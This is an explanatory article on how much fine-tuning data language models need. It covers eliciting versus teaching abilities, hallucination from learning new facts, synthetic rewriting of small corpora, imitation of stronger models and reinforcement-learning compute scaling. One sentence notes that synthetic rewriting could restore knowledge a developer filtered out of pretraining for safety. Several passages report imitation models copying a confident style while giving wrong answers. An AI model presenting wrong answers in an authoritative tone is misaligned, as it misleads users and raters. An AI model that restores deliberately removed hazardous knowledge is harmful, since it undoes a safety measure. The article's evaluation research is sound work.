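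Researchers fine-tuned models on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set, then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes had nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling as the dataset grew. After 100 examples, a model's answers looked right even when they were wrong, so a quick look at its output would suggest that it had learned the task.

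Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA version 84% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time.

That preference weakens the evidence from LIMA's flat curve. ChatGPT graded those answers, and if it also rewarded style over correctness, the grades could have levelled off while other abilities were still improving. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise accepts that much of the difference between base and chat models lies in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

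But steady improvement does not prove that the model is learning something new. A model that can already solve a problem one time in five may need thousands of examples before it does so reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues allowed for both possibilities, saying that fine-tuning either improves a model's reasoning or teaches it to apply that reasoning effectively. Their results rule out the claim that a handful of examples is always enough, but not the weaker claim that most of the ability comes from pretraining. This argument does not cover facts that the model has never seen.

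### Choosing better examples

Some examples improve a model far more than others. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the newer Qwen model on three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions by DeepSeek's R1. The hardest set, from past AIME exams, raised the score on the 2024 exam to 51.5%, about 16 points higher than with the easiest set. So the easiest set must have produced about 35%, twice the untuned model's score, although its problems were far below the level of the exam. Easy problems are unlikely to teach competition mathematics, but long solutions to them can show a model how to reason at length.

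When they instead kept the same 500 problems and varied the solutions, models trained on the best-organised and most thoroughly checked solutions scored about 15 points higher than models trained on the tersest. Judgements of quality can be wrong, though. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B separately on the LIMO data and on a set it labelled low quality. The model trained on the low-quality set averaged 68.8% over four tests, compared with 61.6% for the one trained on LIMO.

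Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, tried to measure what makes a dataset useful in terms of its coverage and depth. Coverage is the range of subjects and tasks in the dataset. They estimated it by placing the instructions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and counting the occupied cells in a 500 by 500 grid. Depth is how much there is to learn from one example. They estimated it by multiplying the number of skills the example requires by the drop in loss per token on its answer after some initial fine-tuning.

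They argued that a model learns nearly the same thing from examples in the same small region of the map, so it gains most from the most informative one and little more from its neighbours. Doubling the size of a dataset can therefore add little new information, which is one way to explain LIMA's flat curve.

To test this, Wu and colleagues drew 36 datasets of 20,000 instructions each from a pool of two million, varying coverage and depth separately, and fine-tuned a model on each. Together, coverage and depth explained over 70% of the variation in loss on held-out instructions. The number of examples could not explain any of this variation, because all 36 datasets were the same size. They then built a method that selects examples for both properties, and report that it improves performance faster per added example than random selection does.

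The held-out instructions came from the same varied pool, so the test favours training sets with broad coverage. Someone fine-tuning a model for one narrow task may do better with closely similar examples.

Removing redundant examples might change the shape of the curve. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) shows in theory that error can fall exponentially with the size of a pruned dataset, given a good enough way to rank which examples are most worth keeping. Under an exponential law, if 1,000 examples halve the reducible error, 2,000 cut it to a quarter and 4,000 to a sixteenth. Under a power law with β = 0.25, reaching a quarter would take 16,000 examples. In experiments with image classifiers, error did fall faster than a power law predicts, though the results didn't establish that the fall was exponential.

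A good ranking of examples is hard to find. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example and keep the best cannot beat the power law when they discard 70% or more of the data. Muennighoff and colleagues kept under 2% of their examples and lost little performance, but they were fine-tuning a capable model and used several criteria together. The model trained on their 1,000 examples scored 50.0% on the AIME, compared with 36.7% when 1,000 examples were chosen at random. Choosing only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than the untuned model.

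### Repeating the same examples

A developer with few examples can also train on them many times. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared repeating examples with adding new ones, while holding the number of weight updates constant. They fine-tuned three base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on written-out reasoning. With one update per example, 51,200 updates could be one pass through 51,200 examples or 128 passes through 400.

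For Olmo3-7B, an open model, the 400 examples gave 12 to 26 percentage points higher accuracy on two AIME exams and a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows the model's average accuracy on the three tests for some of the combinations in between.

| Different examples | Passes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% |
| 25,600 | 2 | 22.6% |
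| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% |

On this measure, each doubling of the data beyond 6,400 examples makes the model worse, because the model sees each example fewer times. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass through the largest dataset, so the settings did not favour repetition.

Much of the improvement from repetition seems to come from models learning to finish their answers within the length limit. After one pass through the training data, models finished only 24% of attempts, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where a model had memorised its training examples. Beyond that point, the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 29.1% after 8 passes to 12.4% after 128. Kopiczko and colleagues found no definite cause for the benefit of repetition.

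The examples didn't have to be correct. Olmo3-7B learned as much from solutions with wrong final answers as from solutions with right ones. After 16 passes, it scored 40.0% on the 2024 exam when trained on the wrong solutions and 37.3% when trained on the right ones. Nearly half of the 1,000 solutions in *s1* were also wrong, by that team's own grading. Wrong solutions seem unlikely to teach a model much mathematics, so these results suggest that it mainly learns a way of working through problems.

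More data still helped when the number of updates also increased. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, quadrupling the updates raised the best share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts from 55.0% to 66.6%, but that share fell from 54.0% to 49.5% when a much weaker model wrote them.

### The same chess games in another format

The format of the training examples can change the result even when their information is the same. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to choose the next move in a chess game. In some versions, the prompt listed all the moves so far in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nc3". In others, the same moves appeared one at a time, as alternating messages between the user and the model.

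Before fine-tuning, small changes to the instructions made a large difference. Among the prompts that almost always produced valid chess notation, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%. Fine-tuning removed most of the variation among the five prompts that presented the game as a single list, and the resulting models often chose the same moves. The models that received the game as alternating messages remained clearly worse and made more illegal moves, though the difference in the quality of their legal moves was less clear.

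Another version of GPT-3.5, built to continue text rather than chat, made legal moves more consistently than any of the fine-tuned models, despite having no chess fine-tuning. Its error rate was about 0.25% with the black pieces and 0.1% with the white. Fine-tuning therefore failed to bring out an ability that a closely related model had.

Other researchers thought the conclusion was too broad. GPT-3.5 had probably seen huge numbers of games in standard notation, so chess may be unusually sensitive to format. More examples, more passes or a different learning rate might have closed the gap, and results can vary between runs. The training moves were the best of several the model itself had proposed, so a poor format may also have given it worse moves to learn from. OpenAI's service may also have trained only a small set of added weights.

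A later experiment found a similar effect on a simpler task. GPT-4o mini learned to classify 256 tweets as positive or negative, using one of four pairs of labels. All four versions also worked in French. But when the instructions asked for the opposite of the usual answer, only the models trained with natural labels ("positive" and "negative", or 1 and 0) ever gave it. The other two were trained with the numbers swapped and with "horizontal" and "vertical". After five months, the researcher had found no systematic way to search for better formats.

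### Why one curve is not an upper limit

A measured curve shows what one team got from one base model with its own examples, format and training settings. It is a lower bound on what the model can do, so others may get much more from it. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 100,000 NuminaMath problems lowered its AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%, while fine-tuning it on 817 other examples raised the score to 57.1%. An evaluator who had tried only the NuminaMath problems might have concluded that fine-tuning could not make this model good at competition mathematics.

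The evaluator would not have discovered this by extending the curve to larger datasets, because the improvement came from different examples. The risk of underestimating a model grows with the number of people who can fine-tune it, since only one of them has to find a better method. A base model's limits still matter, as Qwen1.5's 10.0% on the same examples shows, but an evaluator can't tell from a single curve whether a low score is due to the model or the method.

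### Telling elicitation from teaching

Sampling many answers from the base model before fine-tuning is one way to tell whether fine-tuning teaches a new ability or makes an existing one more reliable. If some of those answers are already correct, fine-tuning may only be making correct answers more frequent. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts therefore has a 73% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts.

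The answers must be hard to guess. Random guessing has a 6% chance of finding the right answer to an AIME problem in 64 attempts. On a question with four options, it has a 68% chance in four attempts, so an occasional correct choice means little. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer helps rule out luck.

Among the 2025 studies, *s1* comes closest to this test. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem from the untuned model and took the most common one, but this was still less accurate than the fine-tuned model. However, a majority vote can miss an ability that is present. If the right answer appears 10 times in 64 and one wrong answer appears 20 times, the wrong answer wins. Settling the matter would require counting the problems that the base model solved at least once and checking whether the fine-tuned model's new successes were mostly among them.

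If the base model never succeeds in thousands of attempts, fine-tuning more likely taught the ability than elicited it, but elicitation remains possible. The base model may be using a bad format, as in the chess experiments, or stopping its reasoning too early. This test can also miss abilities when tasks are long. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts, so evaluators have to sample the steps separately.

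## How much data it takes to teach new knowledge

Teaching a base model something it lacks altogether usually takes far more fine-tuning data than eliciting an ability it already has. Facts are the clearest case. A model that learns to check its work on 800 mathematics problems can also do so on new problems, but learning that the town of Benedict is in Hubbard County doesn't teach it where any other town is.

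Each unrelated fact therefore needs its own examples, and performance doesn't follow the doubling rule. More examples bring almost no improvement on questions about facts missing from the training data, but the number of correct answers about facts in the data can grow in proportion to the number of facts taught. The number of examples needed depends on how many times, and in how many forms, a model must see a fact before it can use it. New skills fall in between, because a procedure carries over to new cases but may rely on facts the model lacks.

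### Facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how models learn unfamiliar facts. They first tested what Google's PaLM 2-S already knew, using questions about people, places and organisations from a public database. They collected 170 answers to each question, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which was true of 36% of the facts, and highly known if its most likely answer was right for all ten prompts.

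They then fine-tuned the model on sets of about 6,000 questions and tested it on facts not in the training set. The table shows the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly at the best stopping point (usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes.

| Facts in the training set | Best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% |
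| Most likely answer right with some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Right only in occasional random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, it had learned most of the known answers in a mixed training set but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the answers, but by then it was giving false answers to questions it used to get right. When the training set consisted entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. The model correctly answered only 3.2% of the unknown test questions, so learning thousands of new facts had taught it almost nothing about other unknown facts.

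Test accuracy fell in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model learned, not to the logarithm of that number. In a regression across all the training sets, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every 10% of the training set that consisted of newly learned unknown facts, and rose by about 0.7 points for every 10% that consisted of known facts the model had learned to answer. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training set, though by less.

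Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model was learning to answer without any basis. When they replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model did answer stayed at 61.8% however long they trained it, but it now answered fewer than 60% of the questions. They tested only one model.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage in newer open models and found a way to avoid most of it. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. As it learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points, from a peak of 93%. They then repeated the training, but saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts and from then on penalised the model for giving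 tokens different probabilities than the copy did. This time it learned nearly as many new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points.

They also proposed a different cause, that new facts interfere with old facts about similar things. To test this, they taught the model which country each invented place was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made by combining parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 with random identifiers. When they made 10,000 names with four degrees of resemblance to real ones, the drop in accuracy grew steadily with the resemblance, from 2.1 to 10.3 points.

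A general habit of guessing would have done similar damage in both cases, so the results favour interference. They don't fully rule out a guessing habit, since a model could learn to guess about things that look like towns but not things that look like serial numbers.

The model learned all the invented facts, even when there were a million. Fine-tuning can therefore store many new facts in a small model if training runs long enough. But these facts simply paired a place with a country, so learning them is a much weaker test than using a fact in a new setting.

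### The peak at 240 examples

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that question-answering accuracy peaked after very few training examples. They fine-tuned five LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions about locations. They sorted the training facts into five groups by how often the base model already got them right, and tested the models on different facts. For every group, accuracy improved between 60 and 240 examples, then levelled off or fell. Models trained on all the available data, thousands of examples per group, did nearly the worst.

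LLaMA 3 8B scored 8.9 points lower after fine-tuning on 1,920 unknown facts than after fine-tuning on 240. The study's headline figure is a fall of up to 14%, but this appears to compare 1,920 unknown facts with 240 facts that the model already got right 25% to 50% of the time. If so, the other published figures imply that increasing the partly known facts from 240 to 1,920 lowered the score by less than 2 points, so the kind of fact mattered more than the number of examples.

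The experiment shows how little data elicitation needs, but it provides little evidence about learning new facts. The models made one pass through the data, so they saw each fact only once, and 240 examples amounted to only 30 weight updates. That was apparently enough to learn the form of the answers. Most of the later changes to the weights were useless or harmful for answering questions. Ye, Yang and colleagues restored the original values of the weights that had changed most, and found they could undo up to 90% of the total change without lowering accuracy. In some cases accuracy rose by more than 10%. Accuracy might peak at a different number of examples with another learning rate or kind of question, so 240 is not a general limit.

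### Training examples that stay unlearned

Some training examples remain unlearned even after the training loss stops falling. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, fine-tuned Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 models on ten datasets and then tested them on the same examples. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question that mixed the original answer with several plausible wrong ones. They counted an example as unlearned if the model answered correctly in fewer than 20% of repeated attempts. On average, 15.3% of the examples were unlearned.

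The models that learned every fact in the earlier experiments had to give short answers in the form they had practised. Xue and colleagues changed the form of the question, which may explain the different results. A model may be able to repeat a sentence from its training data but not recognise it as the best of four options. The multiple-choice test could also miss some failures. A model guessing at random among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, which would be enough to count the example as learned.

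Xue and colleagues traced the failures to five causes. The base model might lack background knowledge the example depends on, or strongly favor an answer that contradicts the example. Two training examples might contradict each other, later examples might overwrite earlier ones, or a rare pattern might need more training. They tested each explanation by applying a remedy for that cause.

To supply missing knowledge, they collected about 20 documents on each unfamiliar subject, mixed them with four times as much general text, and trained the base model on the mixture before fine-tuning it again. Scores on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9.4% to 14.1%. Fine-tuning for more passes barely helped. Repeating an example cannot easily replace background knowledge, because the example may use a term without explaining it. The remedies for the other causes brought gains of about 1 to 3 points,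 though mostly on different tests.

### How knowledge grows with exposure

The best-known evidence that knowledge grows with the logarithm of exposure comes from models trained on images and text. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models do better on things that appeared more often in their pretraining data. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects such as a goldfish or an abbey, from 27 tests of image classification, retrieval and generation. They searched five pretraining datasets, the largest with about 400 million image-caption pairs, and counted the pairs in which each concept appeared in both the image and the caption.

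They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, and 24 generated images from text. On average, performance rose by the same amount each time a concept's frequency increased tenfold. They concluded that these models need "exponentially more data to achieve linear improvements".

That wording closely resembles OpenAI's claim about fine-tuning, but Udandarao and colleagues compared common and rare concepts within models that had already finished pretraining. They did not fine-tune one model on more and more examples. Common things may also be easier to recognise for reasons unrelated to how often they appear. One possible reason is that common concepts have more training images that closely resemble the test images. The team ruled this out by removing the 50 million most similar images from a dataset of 200 million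 and finding that the trend remained.

Even if the same curve held in fine-tuning, it would apply to the number of examples of one concept, not to the size of the whole dataset. As with rare skills, someone who chose examples of that concept would need far less data than someone who gathered it at random.

### Rewriting a small corpus in many forms

Many facts appear in only a few documents. But Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) note in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that a model may need hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. One reason is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot complete "B is A".

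To add the missing variety, they had GPT-4 write new texts based on 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each document, then wrote about how each pair or group of three was related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original amount. They trained Llama 3 8B on the new texts and gave it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the original documents, which it had to answer from memory.

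Llama 3's accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, increasing almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens. That is roughly 2 points per doubling over the eight and a half doublings between the original corpus and the full synthetic one. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the documents. Training on the original documents alone made Llama 3 worse. Simple paraphrases helped, but the benefit of adding more shrank quickly, and the team stopped at 38 million tokens.

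Yang and colleagues explained the curve with a simple mathematical model. Suppose one chapter of a book mentions that a duke is a judge's brother, and another mentions that the judge owns a mill. A learner that only memorises what it reads will know both facts but not how the duke is connected to the mill. A synthetic text about the duke and the mill states the connection, so the learner can memorise that too.

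Each new text fills in some of these connections. The probability that connection i is still missing after t texts is (1 − aᵢ)^t, where aᵢ is the chance that any one text supplies it. Some connections appear early, while others take far longer. Averaged over all connections, accuracy first grows in proportion to the amount of text, then roughly with its logarithm, and levels off once the synthetic texts have stated everything that follows from the source.

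The experiment had not reached that plateau at 455 million tokens, so the point where the curve flattens is predicted rather than measured. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) extends the range to 700 million tokens by combining synthetic documents with synthetic questions and answers. It reports logarithmic growth throughout, so any plateau for that mixture lies further out. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model did 4.4% better than a system that looks up the relevant passages before answering. That would be a gain of 2 to 3 percentage points if the lookup system scored about 60%, as Llama 3 8B did with lookup in the earlier experiments.

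Other recent methods also rely on writing a lot of text about a small source. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), a model uses varied learning strategies to generate its own study material. Models trained this way scored 160% to 312% higher on tests of factual recall than after ordinary fine-tuning on the documents, and the method continued to outperform other ways of generating text up to 4 billion words. *SPA* (2026) describes an experiment that turned 200 short passages into about 120 million tokens, 4,000 times the original amount.

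These results support the claim that equal gains in knowledge require exponentially more training text. But the extra text contains few or no new facts, and a model can write it, so the developer is limited by the cost of generating the text and training on it. The same method might also restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out of pretraining for safety, if somebody had the missing documents.

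### Copying a stronger model's answers

GPT-4's role in these experiments raises the question of how much a weaker model can learn from a stronger one's writing. In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on conversations with ChatGPT and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of such text.

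Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But tests of factual knowledge, programming and general problem solving showed little improvement over the base models, and some scores fell. One test was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. The table shows how two LLaMA models scored on it before and after imitation training.

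| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to 6,000 similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on general conversations made both models worse, while training on 6,000 questions similar to those on the test closed more than half of the larger model's gap with ChatGPT. The training questions were different from the test questions, so they probably helped mainly by showing the model how to give facts it already had.

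Style was much easier to copy. The base model used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. This rose to 50% after 20 million tokens of imitation data and to 81% after 150 million, which is about how often a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt also used a list. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% after the first 20 million tokens. One answer about a machine learning method had ChatGPT's layout and confidence but was completely wrong. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

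Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model would help far more than additional imitation data. The imitation conversations were perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining text, so they could hardly make up for the knowledge LLaMA lacked compared with ChatGPT.

### Why copying reasoning worked better

Two years later, Muennighoff and colleagues and DeepSeek did get large gains on AIME, a difficult math exam, by training models to copy a stronger model's reasoning. AIME scores count correct final answers, so a convincing style could not have produced these gains.

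One difference is that a typical ChatGPT answer from 2023 gave a conclusion with a short explanation, while a reasoning trace is a long record of attempts, checks and corrections. The trace breaks a hard problem into steps that the smaller model can often manage. Even short intermediate steps had greatly improved the school mathematics scores that Cobbe and colleagues measured. Unlike an isolated fact, a procedure for finding and fixing mistakes also helps with problems the model has never seen.

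The reasoning datasets also matched their tests more closely, since both consisted largely of mathematics and science problems. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitation worked much better when they limited it to one kind of question.

The base models were also much stronger. Qwen2.5 had seen far more mathematics in pretraining than LLaMA. In the LIMO experiments, fine-tuning an older Qwen model with weaker pretraining data on the same solutions led to a far lower AIME score. Part of the ability that seemed to come from the stronger model was therefore already present in the smaller one, and fine-tuning elicited it.

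The 2023 and 2025 experiments differed in all of these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. If the explanation is right, training on copied reasoning should help most when a model can work out the answer from what it has already learned, and much less when the answer depends on facts that were not in its training data. A chemistry model could learn from reasoning traces how to check a calculation, but it would still need to learn an unfamiliar compound's properties from text that states them.

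## Reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own examples

Imitation requires a person or a stronger model to write the answers first. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task and a program rewards the good ones. Developers need tasks that a program can check and enough computing power for many attempts. The number of examples is a poor guide to how much computing power the training takes, so researchers usually plot performance against computing power.

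### The training loop

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical version of the loop, used to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. In each round, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, writing up to about 14,000 tokens of reasoning and solution per attempt. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one, ignoring the reasoning, and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code on a set of tests.

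The training program then compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so each right attempt is 1.5 above it and each wrong one is 0.5 below. The program changes the weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If only one attempt were right, it would be 1.875 above the average, so rare successes have the largest effect. The updated model then tries the next 48 problems.

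Nobody shows the model a worked solution during this process, so it can succeed by a method its developers never thought of. But it gets no help finding which step of a failed attempt went wrong.

### Why examples no longer measure the cost

Khatri and colleagues trained models on about 52,000 problems. One pass through the problems produced about 830,000 attempts and took about 1,500 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour). Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, nearly all of which went to new attempts at problems the model had already tried.

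Repeating a problem is less wasteful in reinforcement learning than in imitation, because the model has changed since the last pass and writes different attempts. *Learning from Less* (2026) describes earlier experiments with Qwen2.5 models in which reusing mathematics problems up to 25 times worked almost as well as using new ones. A developer can therefore double the amount of training without adding any problems, so counting only the problems would miss most of the compute used.

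### Ord's estimate

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, estimated in October 2025 how much performance improves with computing power. He used two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. One plotted scores on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, against the computing power used in reinforcement learning. The other plotted AIME scores against the computing power used to answer the questions.

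On a logarithmic axis, each set of points lay close to a straight line. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 5 points per doubling. A hundredfold increase in computation at answering time raised it from about 20% to 80%, or roughly 9 points per doubling. Since the first slope is about half the second, Ord concluded that reinforcement learning must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. A later chart, which also covered OpenAI's o3, is consistent with this: the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

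He also offered an explanation. In pretraining, the text supplies a correct answer for every token. In the loop described above, the model may write 11 million tokens in one round and get only 768 pass-or-fail results.

Early gains were still cheap, because companies began with very little reinforcement learning. If its cost rises from 1% of the cost of pretraining to 10%, the total cost of training grows by only 9%. Once the two costs are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord also estimated that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. This figure is much less certain, because it combines his slopes with separate estimates of how computation used in answering compares with computation used in pretraining.

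The slopes are also rough, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and the charts cover one company's models on one exam. Critics replied that the slope reflects the training methods of the time, and that companies have strong reasons to find better ones. Others answered that an unknown future method is not a basis for a forecast. Measurements of how much the method matters are more useful than either argument.

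### S-shaped curves

Khatri and colleagues made such measurements in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They fitted this formula to the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 held-out problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C is the computing power used so far, C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve is a saturating one, with computing power instead of examples on the horizontal axis.

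In their 16,000-GPU-hour runs, B was about 2 for the best recipe. At that value, a model makes 6% of its total gain by a quarter of C_mid, 20% by half of C_mid, 50% by C_mid, 80% by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid. The middle of such a curve looks logarithmic, and Ord presumed that the OpenAI charts showed this part.

The team tested the S-curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and predicting the rest. The results up to 100,000 GPU-hours closely followed the prediction. The S-curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the measured success rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%. When the team left out the points before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

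This test is better than those in most of the supervised experiments, but it covers only one doubling beyond the fitted data. A similar test on a larger model went somewhat further, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the test provides little evidence about other tasks.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe. With an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer attempts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the computing power for reinforcement learning. Some recipes that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. These results partly support Ord's critics, because they show that a better method can improve performance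 more than several doublings of computing power. They also show that the gains from each recipe level off, whereas a straight-line trend implies that they continue indefinitely.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly compared a logarithmic curve with an S-curve. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350, which nearly doubled the computing power used. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 updates.

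After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic curve. The other model levelled off, and the S-curve predicted its average score better. Predictions were accurate on mathematics tests but less reliable for programming and planning. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported logarithmic gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model in 2026. The evidence therefore fits a curve that is close to logarithmic over a limited range and eventually bends, but it does not show where the bend will come for a new recipe, model or set of tasks.

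With B at 2, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes nine times the computing power, whereas going from 20% to 80% on Ord's charts takes 10,000 times. One possible reason for the difference is that his charts span two models, and o3 may have had a better recipe and new tasks. Several short S-curves, one after another, could look like a long straight line. If so, further progress depends on how quickly developers can supply new recipes and tasks, as well as on computing power.

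### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme case of learning from few examples. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba built for mathematics, on one geometry problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

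Training on another single problem, which asked for the wind speed given the pressure on a sail, worked about as well. The base model could already do nearly all of the problem, and 58% of its answers before training were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. Training on this one example still took a great deal of computing. The model attempted the problem 1,024 times in each round and reached its best score after 1,860 rounds, or about 1.9 million attempts.

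The model mastered the wind problem within 100 rounds, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand rounds. Near the end of training, its reasoning about the wind problem had turned into gibberish in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. Its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

Wang and colleagues then changed the reward to find out where the improvement came from. The table shows the model's best MATH500 score after training on the wind problem.

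| Answer that earned the reward | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| 12.8, the slightly inaccurate answer in the dataset | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gave | 57.0% |
| 929725, an answer it practically never gave | 64.4% |
| None, only an incentive to vary its wording | 63.4% |

In the last row, the training program made the model's choice of tokens less predictable without using the answers. This produced about 70% of the full method's gain, partly because the base model often failed to present an answer properly. In one sample, it repeated a stray word and never reached a final answer. Wang and colleagues found that fixing the format might account for most of the improvement from training on some problems, and for a similarly large share of the improvement from the full dataset. Training on the wind problem brought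 a clear gain beyond fixing the format.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score also inflates the results. A control run with every part of the training signal switched off still reached 39.8%, nearly 4 points above the starting score.

The effect was much smaller in a different family of models. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the wind problem raised its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, and its average over the six tests from 17.5% to 19.0%. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised the average only slightly more, to 19.8%. This suggests that the Qwen model had a lot of mathematical ability that it was failing to use, so these experiments don't show that one problem can teach a model mathematics. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the method to other subjects, reporting that one specially designed problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology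 more than larger datasets did.

### Whether it adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever does more than elicit abilities the model already has. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They gave the models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

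The trained models solved more problems than the base models they started from when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

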